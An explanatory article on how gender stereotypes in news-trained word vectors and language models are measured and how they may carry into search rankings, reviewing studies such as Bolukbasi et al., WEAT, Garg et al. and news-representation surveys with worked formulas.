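# How gender stereotypes in language models trained on news articles are reproduced in search and ranking

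## What does it mean to say that a search system has learned a gender stereotype?

A search engine ranks documents by how well they answer a query. Many search systems now do this with the help of language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how people use words. That text contains gender stereotypes, which are widely held beliefs about what women and men are like or do, such as the belief that nurses are women. A model can learn the same associations, and for about a decade researchers have worried that these could affect which pages rank highest.

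The best-known case is a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, trained on Google News articles. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found common stereotypes in these vectors and described a hypothetical search that ranks a student called John above a student called Mary, even though their web pages differ only in the names.

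The phrase "has learned a stereotype" does not mean that the system believes anything. It is shorthand for a chain of four claims:

1. The articles associate certain jobs or traits with women or with men.
2. A model trained on the articles stores that association in its numbers.
3. A ranker, the program that scores and sorts documents, gives different scores because of it.
4. People see a different list, and perhaps think or decide differently as a result.

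### From articles to numbers

The simplest way to get word meanings from a corpus, the text a model is trained on, is to count which words occur near each other. In Wikipedia counts given in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" occurs near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. Each word's counts form a list of numbers called a word vector, and words that occur near similar words have similar vectors. Word2vec, the method behind the Google News vectors, instead learns a much shorter list for each word (300 numbers in the Google case) by adjusting the numbers until they help predict which words occur nearby.

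The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point the same way:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w means "multiply the matching numbers and add up the results", and |v| is the length of v. The cosine runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Suppose, with invented figures, that each word had only two numbers, with "nurse" = (3, 4), "she" = (4, 3) and "he" = (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The cosine for "nurse" and "she" is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, and for "nurse" and "he" it is (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.6. In this example "nurse" leans female, and the evidence is the gap between 0.96 and 0.6. The 0.96 alone would be weak evidence, since a word for a person will have something in common with any pronoun.

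Word2vec gives each word a single vector that combines all its meanings, and this can produce results that look like gender bias. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (Fabris, Purpura and colleagues, 2020) used the Google News vectors to score 249 test queries by how far they lean towards female or male words. "Child labor" was among the ten most female queries. The query is about work, but the vector for "labor" also reflects the word's use for giving birth.

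In the strict sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Developers train it by having it make that prediction repeatedly on a very large corpus. A modern language model computes a new vector for each word in each sentence, so "labor" no longer has the same vector in "child labor" and "labor ward". Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, examined three early models of this kind, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found that a fixed vector could explain on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors across contexts.

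So a finding about the Google News vectors doesn't automatically apply to a current model. But a current model could still learn a stereotype from its training text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example that if "The professor said that" is repeatedly followed by "he" in the training text, a model might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns.

### From numbers to a ranking

Rankers fall into three families, and the differences between them matter a good deal for gender.

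A lexical ranker scores a document by the query words it contains. Jurafsky and Martin work through the query "sweet love" on some tiny documents. "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" scores 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" only 0.0779, mostly because the second lacks "love". Rare words count for more. The weight of a word is the logarithm (base 10) of N/df, where N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. A word found in one of Shakespeare's 37 plays gets 1.57, and a word found in all of them gets 0. BM25, a widely used lexical ranker, adds two corrections, so that each further repetition of a word adds less to the score and long documents do not rank higher just because they are long. The formula uses nothing else about the document, so changing "Mary" to "John" on a page does not change its BM25 score for the query "nurse".

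Lexical rankers can miss relevant documents that use different words from the query. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* that a query for "computer" should find a page about a "PC". An embedding-based ranker addresses this by comparing word vectors, also called embeddings. The simplest one that Fabris and colleagues tested averages the vectors of the words in the query, does the same for each document, and sorts the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. But every word in a document then shifts its average, including names and pronouns. If the vector for "Mary" is closer to "nurse" than the vector for "John" is, that difference directly affects the score.

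A neural ranker is a neural network trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant documents. It may start from the same word vectors as an embedding-based ranker, but training determines how much each aspect of them counts. Newer designs use a language model to process the text. One version, the bi-encoder, turns the query and the document into vectors separately and compares them. This resembles an embedding-based ranker, except that relevance examples have shaped the vectors. Another version processes the query and document together, which is more accurate but far too slow to run on a whole collection.

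Large search systems therefore combine rankers. According to Xu and colleagues, they "almost universally" work in stages. A fast ranker, such as BM25 or a bi-encoder, fetches several hundred or a few thousand candidates from what may be billions of documents, and a slower one puts them in their final order. A gender association could enter at either stage. In the second stage it moves a page up or down the list, but in the first it can remove the page altogether, because the slower ranker scores only the pages that the fast one fetched. An experiment on a single ranker therefore doesn't show what a complete search engine would do.

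### Three things that go by the name of gender bias

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that they used the word for a wide range of system behaviours, which harm different people in different ways. In search, at least three of these behaviours need to be distinguished.

In one sense, a search system has learned a gender stereotype if its results link a job or trait with a gender in the way that common belief does. Fabris and colleagues distinguish a direct form ("She is affectionate") from an indirect form ("The nurse is affectionate"), which mentions no woman but pairs a job and a trait that are both stereotypically female. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts positive and neutral generalisations as stereotyping too,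 because they also treat the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else.

Another pattern is male skew, in which results mention men more than women, whether or not a stereotype would predict it. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise lists under-representation separately from stereotyping.

A search system can also treat people unequally when they differ only in gender. A swap test checks for this by changing only the name or the gendered words in a text and measuring whether its score or rank changes.

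Search results for "nurse" can repeat a stereotype, skew male, or depend on the names in the documents, and each can happen without the other two. If nearly every article about nurses in a news archive describes a caring woman, BM25 will return results as stereotyped as the archive. The results have no male skew, and a swap test would show no change in ranking because BM25 ignores the names. If the archive's editors had instead favored stories about men who go into nursing, the same ranker would return more men than women, a male skew that runs against the stereotype. In a directory of nurses, a ranker might place John's entry one position above Mary's only because of their names, even though the entries are otherwise identical. If that page lists five women and five men, it has no skew and repeats no stereotype.

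"Doctor" would be a poorer example than "nurse". *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites earlier research in which image searches for "doctor" returned more men than women. A general skew toward men and a gender stereotype could each produce that result, so counting the pictures cannot show which is responsible. For "nurse", a general skew would favor pictures of men, while the stereotype would favor pictures of women.

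It is harder to say what an unbiased list would look like. Most nurses are women, and a list that reflects this may be accurate. Fabris and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how strongly the language of search results leaned towards the same gender as the query, using a collection of about 528,000 news documents. Randomly chosen documents showed almost no such tendency, but an ideal search engine, which returned exactly the documents that human assessors had marked as relevant, did. Part of this tendency is legitimate, since articles that answer a query about in vitro fertilisation will talk about women. Fabris and colleagues therefore compare each ranker with the ideal engine and attribute only the excess to the ranker. This seems the right comparison for judging a ranker, although it leaves out any slant that journalists had already put into the relevant articles.

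### Portrayal, and who gets the job

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. In the definitions Blodgett and colleagues use, a representational harm arises when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. An allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups.

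One list of search results can both deny a person an opportunity and misrepresent a group. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a hiring search built on word vectors might rank documents with women's names lower when a company looks for programmers. A woman whose CV is ranked too low to be seen loses a chance of a job. A student who looks through the same list sees hardly any women who program, so the list also portrays women in general as unlikely to be programmers. Attention is also a resource that a ranking distributes, and Fabris and colleagues class exposure to readers alongside jobs and credit.

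The relationship between the two harms is less settled. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) says that representational harms often contribute to allocational ones but are also damaging in themselves. Corvi and colleagues distinguish a system's behavior from its effects in the world, and count only the effects as harm. They argue that one such effect, further entrenching a social hierarchy, happens when the system produces its output, while people's beliefs may change then or later. Their framework concerns systems that generate text, but if the argument carries over to search, a page of stereotyped results does harm before anyone has measured its effect on readers' beliefs.

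Someone who accepts that argument may still want to measure the effect on readers, because inspecting the ranking cannot show whether readers come away with a different idea of who becomes a nurse. Fabris and colleagues concede that without a user study they cannot properly discuss whether their score predicts such an effect.

Researchers have often cited the harm a stereotype might do in a working system without measuring that harm. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some papers justified studying stereotypes by citing their effects on CV screening, but many of these never measured the effects. This was especially common in papers on word vectors, because vectors are usually used as input to another system.

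Each of the four claims in the chain needs its own evidence, because an association present at one link may be weaker or absent at the next. When Fabris and colleagues compared the three families of rankers, the embedding-based ones reinforced stereotypes the most. Two neural rankers that took the Google News vectors as input did so less, apparently because training had reduced the weight of the gender information. The lexical rankers scored close to the ideal engine. The sizes of these differences call for some caution, since the score itself relies on word vectors, and both neural rankers are older designs that do not use a language model such as BERT. Still, the vectors plainly contained the stereotype, and much of it did not reach the neural rankings. Conversely, BM25 stores no associations between words, but it will still return a stereotyped page when it searches a stereotyped archive.

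## Do word vectors trained on news articles carry gender stereotypes?

Google released its news vectors without the articles they were trained on. The articles contain about 100 billion words and are not public, according to the workshop paper *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). So nobody outside Google can count how often "she" is used for a nurse in the articles. Researchers have to measure which words lie closer to female words in the vectors and which lie closer to male ones.

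In the main study, Bolukbasi and colleagues remark that one might have hoped to find little gender bias in word vectors trained on Google News articles, because many of its writers are professional journalists.

### How far an occupation leans

Their simplest measurement needs only two reference words. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction, and the position of any other word along it shows how far that word leans towards "she" (a positive number) or "he" (a negative one). If every vector has length 1, the formula is

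lean(w) = w · (she − he) / |she − he|

In the invented vectors from the previous section, "nurse" had a cosine of 0.96 with "she" and 0.6 with "he", a gap of 0.36. When all the vectors are scaled to length 1, "she" and "he" are about 0.63 apart, so "nurse" has a lean of 0.36 / 0.63, or about 0.57.

The team started from the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases in the Google News vocabulary and dropped any that were very long or contained capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They also set aside occupations such as "businesswoman", whose spelling indicates gender. Of the remaining occupations, "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist", "librarian", "socialite" and "hairdresser" leaned furthest towards "she", while "maestro", "skipper", "protege", "philosopher", "captain" and "architect" leaned furthest towards "he". The female list is mostly predictable. The male list is less so,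 because "protege" is not really an occupation and "skipper" and "captain" probably appear because of sports coverage.

To test whether these leanings match common belief, the team recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ten workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and the leanings was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. This agreement is moderate, so the vectors broadly match the workers' ratings but must misplace many individual occupations.

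The pattern also appears outside news. The team repeated the measurement on vectors trained on general web text with a different method, GloVe, and the resulting ranking of occupations correlated with the news-based ranking at 0.81.

### The gender direction

A single pair of words is an unreliable way to measure gender in word vectors. "Man" also appears in "oh man!" and "man the station", and "grandfather" can be a verb meaning to exempt something from a new rule. The difference between female and male words also varies from pair to pair, so "grandmother" minus "grandfather" is not parallel to "gal" minus "guy".

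Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, after checking each against human judgement. They asked crowd workers to suggest words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are female or male by stereotype, such as "sewing" or "football". For each list, they kept the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often. They then used each pair to sort the words. With the she–he pair, for example, they classed a word as female if it lay closer to "she" than to "he".

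| Pair | Definition words sorted correctly | Stereotype words sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

These may be the most persuasive numbers in the paper, because people chose the stereotype words without looking at the vectors, and 89% of the words still fall on the expected side when sorted by "she" and "he". The words are easy cases, though, since each one made the list because many people thought of it.

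The team then used principal component analysis to reduce the ten differences to one direction. This method finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then finds further lines in the same way, each at right angles to the earlier ones, and calculates each line's share of the total variation. For the ten gender pairs, the first line accounted for most of the variation. For ten random vectors, the shares declined gradually, so chance does not explain the first line's large share for the gender pairs. That line is the gender direction, g, which the team later used to remove gender associations from the vectors.

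With g in hand, they could put a number on a whole set of words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

N is a set of words that should be gender-neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over all of them. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with g counts as full bias, while at c = 1, the formula gives the average absolute value of the cosine. For 327 occupations, with c = 1, the result was 0.08.

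The paper says this confirms that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. That reading is a little generous, because two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the typical occupation word leans not quite twice as far as a random vector would. The formula also ignores signs, so it would give the same 0.08 if "nurse" leaned male and "captain" leaned female. Because DirectBias measures only the size of the leanings, the evidence that they match stereotypes comes from the crowd ratings and the sorting test.

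### Softball and the receptionist

A stereotype can also connect two words that are both neutral in themselves. In the Google News vectors "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and the likeliest reason is that both "receptionist" and "softball" lean female. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. Their measure takes the gender component out of both vectors and records how much of the similarity disappears:

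β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ] / (w · v)

The vector w⊥ is what remains of w after subtracting its component along g. Suppose, with invented figures, that two words have a cosine of 0.30 and components along g of 0.4 and 0.5. Gender contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the 0.30, and everything else contributes 0.10. Rescaling the remainders to length 1 turns that 0.10 into about 0.126. The similarity therefore drops by 0.174, so β is 0.174 / 0.30, or 58%.

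For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. It was 35% for "waitress", 29% for "registered nurse" and 20% for "bookkeeper", but −1% for "pitcher", which has an obvious connection with softball. For football, "footballer" scored 2% and "businessman" 31%. So the measure separates words that belong to the sport from words that seem to be associated with it because of gender. The exact percentages are less reliable. The team concede that nobody knows the true share of gender in any of these similarities, and a small change can remove most of the value of a weak similarity.

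Indirect bias matters for search because it can affect a document's score even when the document contains no names or pronouns. A CV that lists softball as a hobby could pass a test that swaps gendered names and pronouns, and still score differently from one that lists football.

### The famous analogy

The Google News word vectors complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". Most people who have heard of this research know it from this analogy, which is in its title. The usual way to complete such analogies is to add and subtract word vectors, then find the word nearest the result. For "man is to king as woman is to ...", the calculation is king − man + woman, and the nearest word is "queen".

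Bolukbasi and colleagues did not rest their count of stereotyped analogies on questions like this, which a person has to think up. They had a program generate pairs of words by the score

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

A pair scores well if x differs from y in the same direction as "she" differs from "he". The threshold δ, set at 1, keeps the two words reasonably close in meaning. Ten crowd workers judged whether each of the top 150 pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. By the paper's count, at least half of the workers found 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king, and at least half found 29 stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. In the appendix ratings, however, those 29 pairs each got at least six stereotype votes, and another nine got exactly five. Midwife–doctor was the only pair that all ten workers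 called a stereotype. Some pairs got at least half the votes on both questions, such as hairdresser–barber, which six workers found appropriate and five found stereotyped.

In the workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues extended the list to the 1,000 pairs whose difference is most similar to that between "she" and "he". Of the workers' judgements, 21% were "stereotyped" and 32% were "nonsensical", and for 505 of the pairs no worker saw a stereotype. Stereotypes were therefore common among these pairs, but still a minority.

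The programmer example is flawed because of a rule in the software. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the standard analogy code forbids any word in the question from being the answer. Given "man", "computer programmer" and "woman", it cannot return "computer programmer", however close that word is. When Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and ran the standard method on the Google News vectors, the answer was "computer programmer". The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ..." also changed, from "nurse" to "doctor".

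This is a serious objection to the example. "Homemaker" is the nearest word only after the code has excluded the best one. If the only unbiased answer is excluded, a biased-looking answer is not evidence of bias.

It doesn't follow that the vector for "computer programmer" is neutral. Nissim and colleagues also ran a standard set of ordinary analogies without the rule that excludes words in the question, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the method returned one of those words. A typical result was "man is to king as woman is to king", even though "king" is plainly gendered. Adding "woman" and subtracting "man" moves a vector only a short way, so the starting word is often still the nearest. The analogy question is therefore a poor test of whether a word's vector is gendered, since the rule prevents the neutral answer and removing it often produces that answer even for plainly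 gendered words.

The program that generated the 150 pairs could not have produced "doctor–doctor" either, because a pair made of the same word twice has a difference of zero and scores 0. Its answers also depend on arbitrary settings. Nissim and colleagues used its formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." and got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and "gynecologist" with 100,000. With 10,000 words and a threshold of 0.8, the answer was "doctors". "Gynecologist" may reflect the gender of the patients rather than of the doctor. Similarly, the standard method completes "man is to doctor as dog is to ..." with "veterinarian", a person who treats dogs.

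People also choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Nissim and colleagues report that one team studying racial stereotypes accidentally ran a query backwards and still found a result that appeared to support its hypothesis.

These problems with analogies don't affect the measured leanings of occupations, which are better evidence of stereotypes. To compute a lean, a program compares one word with "she" and "he". It doesn't search for a best answer or rule any out, and a neutral word can score zero. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors encode human biases, but object to using analogies to prove it. "Computer programmer", the term in the famous analogy, is only the 57,255th most frequent entry in the Google News vocabulary, so it was not among the 26,377 words on which the 2016 study made most of its measurements.

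### A test borrowed from psychology

The other main evidence comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which adapts the Implicit Association Test to word vectors. In the original test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity between vectors instead of speed.

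WEAT needs four lists of words. X and Y are the two groups under comparison, such as technical and caring occupations, and A and B are the two poles, such as male and female terms. The first step gives each word w in X and Y a lean:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

The next compares the two groups and gives an effect size, d:

d = (mean s in X − mean s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

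Here is an invented example with two words in each group:

| Word | Group | Mean cosine with male terms | Mean cosine with female terms | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | X | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| engineer | X | 0.28 | 0.22 | +0.06 |
| nurse | Y | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| librarian | Y | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The mean of s is 0.08 in X and −0.08 in Y, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.086, so d is 0.16 / 0.086, or 1.86. The largest possible value of d is 2, according to an early draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016).

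The test checks whether chance could produce such a difference by shuffling the words between X and Y in every possible way and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six. The gender tests use sixteen words in two groups of eight, which allows 12,870 splits.

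Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and repeated it on the Google News vectors. They took their word lists from published psychological studies, which protects them from the charge of hunting for words that would give a striking result. The career list, for instance, runs "executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career". The gender results, as effect sizes, were these:

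| Comparison | People | Web vectors | Google News vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, with career and family words | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths and arts words, with male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts words, with male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

All three associations run in the stereotyped direction in the news vectors and are statistically significant, though maths and arts only modestly so (p = 0.027). Comparing d across the rows cannot show that the vectors carry a stronger career stereotype than people do, because d describes variation among people in the human studies and among sixteen words in WEAT.

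The objection to analogies does not apply to WEAT or to the occupation leanings, because neither measure excludes any answer. If maths words and arts words leaned equally towards male terms, WEAT's effect size, d, would be zero.

### Stereotypes or employment figures?

Most nurses are women, so a vector for "nurse" that leans female might reflect the workforce rather than a stereotype. Caliskan and colleagues tested this with 50 single-word occupation names. For each one, they computed a score much like s above and compared it with the percentage of women in that occupation in US government figures for 2015. The correlation was 0.90 for the web vectors. They repeated the test with first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jesse, and the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

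A correlation of 0.90 means that the share of women accounts for about 81% of the variation in the scores, so these vectors arguably contain facts about who does which job. A program can still do damage when it applies a fact about a group to a person, for example by wrongly ranking Mary's page below John's because fewer programmers are women.

The Google News vectors follow employment less closely. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) scored each occupation by its average distance from words for men minus its average distance from words for women. They compared these scores with the 2015 workforce and found that the share of women in an occupation accounted for 49.9% of the variation. Occupations with about as many women as men scored close to zero. The two teams used different vectors, occupations and formulas,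 any of which could help explain the gap between 81% and 50%.

Something besides employment may therefore contribute to an occupation's lean, and Garg and colleagues checked whether it was stereotype. They predicted each occupation's lean from its share of women and kept the error, the part that employment failed to explain. They did the same with stereotype ratings that the 2016 team had collected from crowd workers. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.811. When the news vectors made an occupation more female than its share of women predicted, the crowd workers usually rated it as more female than predicted too.

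This is the best evidence that the Google News vectors carry stereotypes in the strict sense of widely held beliefs, in addition to accurate statistics. However, the raters were Americans on one website and may not represent the country. The articles also date from before 2015, so some of the apparent stereotypes could reflect an older workforce that both the journalists and the raters remembered.

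### A century of text

Garg and colleagues applied the same method to historical text, using nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained these vectors on historical American English and digitised books. In every decade, the gender leanings of occupations correlated significantly with census figures for women's employment, though in the weakest decade employment accounted for only 12% of the variation. As women entered more occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average occupation's leaning shifted from male towards neutral.

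These older vectors also placed occupations closer to words for men in every decade, even when an occupation had equal numbers of women and men. This resembles male skew more than a stereotype, because it applies to occupations in general, regardless of what people believe about each one.

Adjectives show a similar pattern, but with more noise. Their gender associations changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement in the United States. In 1910, the adjectives most associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate". By 1990, the top adjectives were "maternal", "morbid", "artificial", "physical" and "caring", though it is unclear what belief about women "morbid" reflects. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women from the 1960s on, while words for physical appearance showed no significant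 change.

Garg and colleagues checked the vectors' gender associations for adjectives against two surveys, from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how strongly they associated 230 adjectives with men or women. The ratings and the vectors agreed more than would be expected by chance, but for the survey that matched less closely, one accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the other. Vectors are evidently a much better guide to beliefs about jobs than to beliefs about character.

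Word vectors trained on books also carry gender stereotypes. In *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, Jones, Amin and colleagues tracked words for career, family, science and arts through millions of digitised books from 1800 to 2000. The stereotyped associations weakened over the two centuries, but by the end career and science words were still more strongly associated with men than with women.

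### How far to trust WEAT

An effect size of 1.89 is well above 0.8, which usually counts as large in psychology, but large values are easy to get with WEAT. A high d means that the two groups separate cleanly, even if the distance between them is tiny. In the invented example above, dividing all four values of s by ten leaves each word barely leaning, but d is still 1.86 because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

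d also doesn't show whether each group of words leans male or female. Adding 0.10 to every value of s would make "librarian" lean male as well, but d would still be 1.86. WEAT would therefore miss a general tilt towards men like the one Garg and colleagues found in the historical vectors. It could also give the same score to two different corpora, one that ties women to family and is neutral about men, and another that ties men to careers and is neutral about women.

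*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect in WEAT may not be statistically significant, because the test calculates its p-value by shuffling words, and short lists allow few shuffles. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with all WEAT results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and others that the test systematically overestimates bias. If so, the results for maths and science are the most doubtful, since they were the smallest.

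The choice of words matters a good deal because each list has only eight. The science list includes "Einstein" and "NASA" alongside "physics" and "chemistry", and the arts list includes "Shakespeare". Two of the sixteen words are names of famous men, whose closeness to "he" has little to do with beliefs about science or art. Because there is one name in each list, their effects may by chance partly cancel out.

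*Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) tested whether the results hold when the training method, corpus or language changes. On the same Wikipedia text, the career and family test gave effect sizes of 1.78, 1.75 and 1.83 with three training methods. The science and arts test gave 1.28 and 1.30 with two of those methods, but only 0.39, which was not significant, with CBOW, one of the two versions of word2vec. GloVe vectors trained on tweets still gave 1.2 for career and family, but the maths and arts association disappeared (−0.2, not significant). Across seven languages, career and family ranged from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian, and science and arts from 0.05 in German to 1.72 in Turkish. The career stereotype therefore looks robust, but the science result varies with the vectors used, so anyone citing WEAT as evidence for it should specify them.

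The formula for measuring a word's lean seems to matter less. In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) compared their formula with the direct bias measure from the 2016 study, using vectors trained on an online forum. The two formulas shared about 277 of the 300 adjectives that each ranked as leaning furthest towards women. The overlap for men was almost the same.

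Word vectors are also less reliable for rare words. Uncommon names appear less often in the Google News corpus, which is roughly a tenth the size of the web corpus that Caliskan and colleagues used. In their test of whether young people's names are closer to pleasant words than old people's names are, the effect size d was 1.21 with the web vectors and −0.08, essentially zero, with the news vectors. In a test comparing European-American and African-American names, it fell from 1.41 to 0.58. The team attributed the weaker results to noise from infrequent words.

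The gender test that uses names did not have this problem, probably because "John", "Paul", "Lisa" and "Sarah" are common in newspapers. It is also the test closest to the hypothetical search in which two students' pages differ only by name. But a ranker sorts pages by their raw similarity to the query, and d is a standardized difference, so it does not show whether the gap between John and Mary is wide enough to change the order of their pages.

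## How do the stereotypes get from the articles into the vectors?

Because the Google News articles are not public, researchers have studied other news. They have counted the women and men in it and worked out how training on such text affects the vectors. One team has traced a stereotype in a set of vectors back to individual newspaper articles.

### Women and men in the news

Every five years since 1995, volunteers in the Global Media Monitoring Project have recorded who appears in the news on a single day. The latest round, on 6 May 2025, covered 30,049 stories in 94 countries. Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina (2025) report in *Who Makes the News?* that women made up 26% of the people in print, radio and television news, and 29% on news websites. The figure for print and broadcast news rose from 17% in 1995 to 24% in 2010, but has risen only two points since.

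Those totals show a male skew, but the roles in which women and men appear look more like a stereotype. In print and broadcast news, women were 42% of the people who spoke from personal experience but only 23% of the experts. They were 73% of the people described only as homemakers or parents, but only 22% of science and technology professionals, 19% of politicians and 13% of sportspeople. Stories mentioned the family status of 16% of the women and 5% of the men.

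Rao and Taboada (2021), in *Gender Bias in the News*, analysed 612,343 articles that seven Canadian outlets published in English over two years. Their program identified the people mentioned and quoted in each article and looked up their gender, largely from their names. Averaged over the seven outlets, women were 25.7% of the people mentioned and 27.9% of the people quoted. Lifestyle, entertainment and healthcare featured most in articles that quoted more women than men, and business, politics and sports in articles that quoted more men.

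Habereder, Kneib and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News*, followed the same Canadian project from 2019 to 2024. They split the articles by topic and by the region they covered, and more than 85% of the resulting series showed no movement towards parity. Topic mattered more than region. Women's average share of quotes was about 25% in most of the data and 31% in a smaller group made up largely of health and culture.

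The skew also appears in the left-leaning German daily *taz*. *taz2024full* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.8 million of the paper's articles from 1980 to 2024 and found more men than women throughout, though the gap has narrowed in recent years. In the same articles, *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) found that men were more often the subject of a sentence or the speaker of a quotation, and women more often the object. Word vectors probably lose most of this difference in roles, because the usual training methods record which words occur near each other and ignore who does what to whom.

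### From sentences to a table of counts

Training starts with a context window, which sets how many words on each side of a word count as near it. With a window of two, the program takes the sentence "The nurse said she was tired" and pairs "nurse" with "the", "said" and "she". It moves the window through the whole corpus and collects billions of such pairs.

GloVe, the method behind the web-trained vectors in the previous section, first counts the pairs in a large table, where the entry X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i. Raw counts are a poor guide to meaning because common words occur near almost everything. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) therefore built *GloVe* on ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was 1.36 for "water", which is related to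 both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which is related to neither.

They wanted the difference between two word vectors to capture these ratios. If w_i and w_j are the vectors for "ice" and "steam", and u_k is a second kind of vector that stands for word k when it appears as context, then

(w_i − w_j) · u_k = log (P_ik / P_jk)

where P_ik is the probability that a word near i is k. Putting "she" and "he" in place of "ice" and "steam" explains why a gender direction exists at all. The training method is designed so that "she" minus "he" records how much more often each word occurs near one pronoun than near the other.

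GloVe finds the vectors by making this quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

J = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. The part in the second brackets is the error, the difference between the value predicted from the vectors and the logarithm of the actual count. The terms b_i and c_j are single adjustable numbers for each word. They can account for how common the word is, so that the vectors account for the rest. The weight f(X_ij) is (X_ij/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair that occurs once gets a weight of about 0.03, a pair that occurs 50 times gets 0.59, and a pair that never occurs gets 0. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce J.

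### What word2vec learns from the same pairs

Word2vec learns its vectors without building the table. Its skip-gram version learns to distinguish real pairs from fake ones. For each real pair, the program makes k fake pairs by combining the same word with randomly chosen words, choosing common words more often. It then adjusts the vectors so that w · c, the dot product of a word's vector and a context vector, is high for real pairs and low for fake ones.

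Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends up. If the vectors are long enough to fit every pair exactly, the best possible solution is

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI is pointwise mutual information, a much older measure of how strongly two words go together:

PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ]

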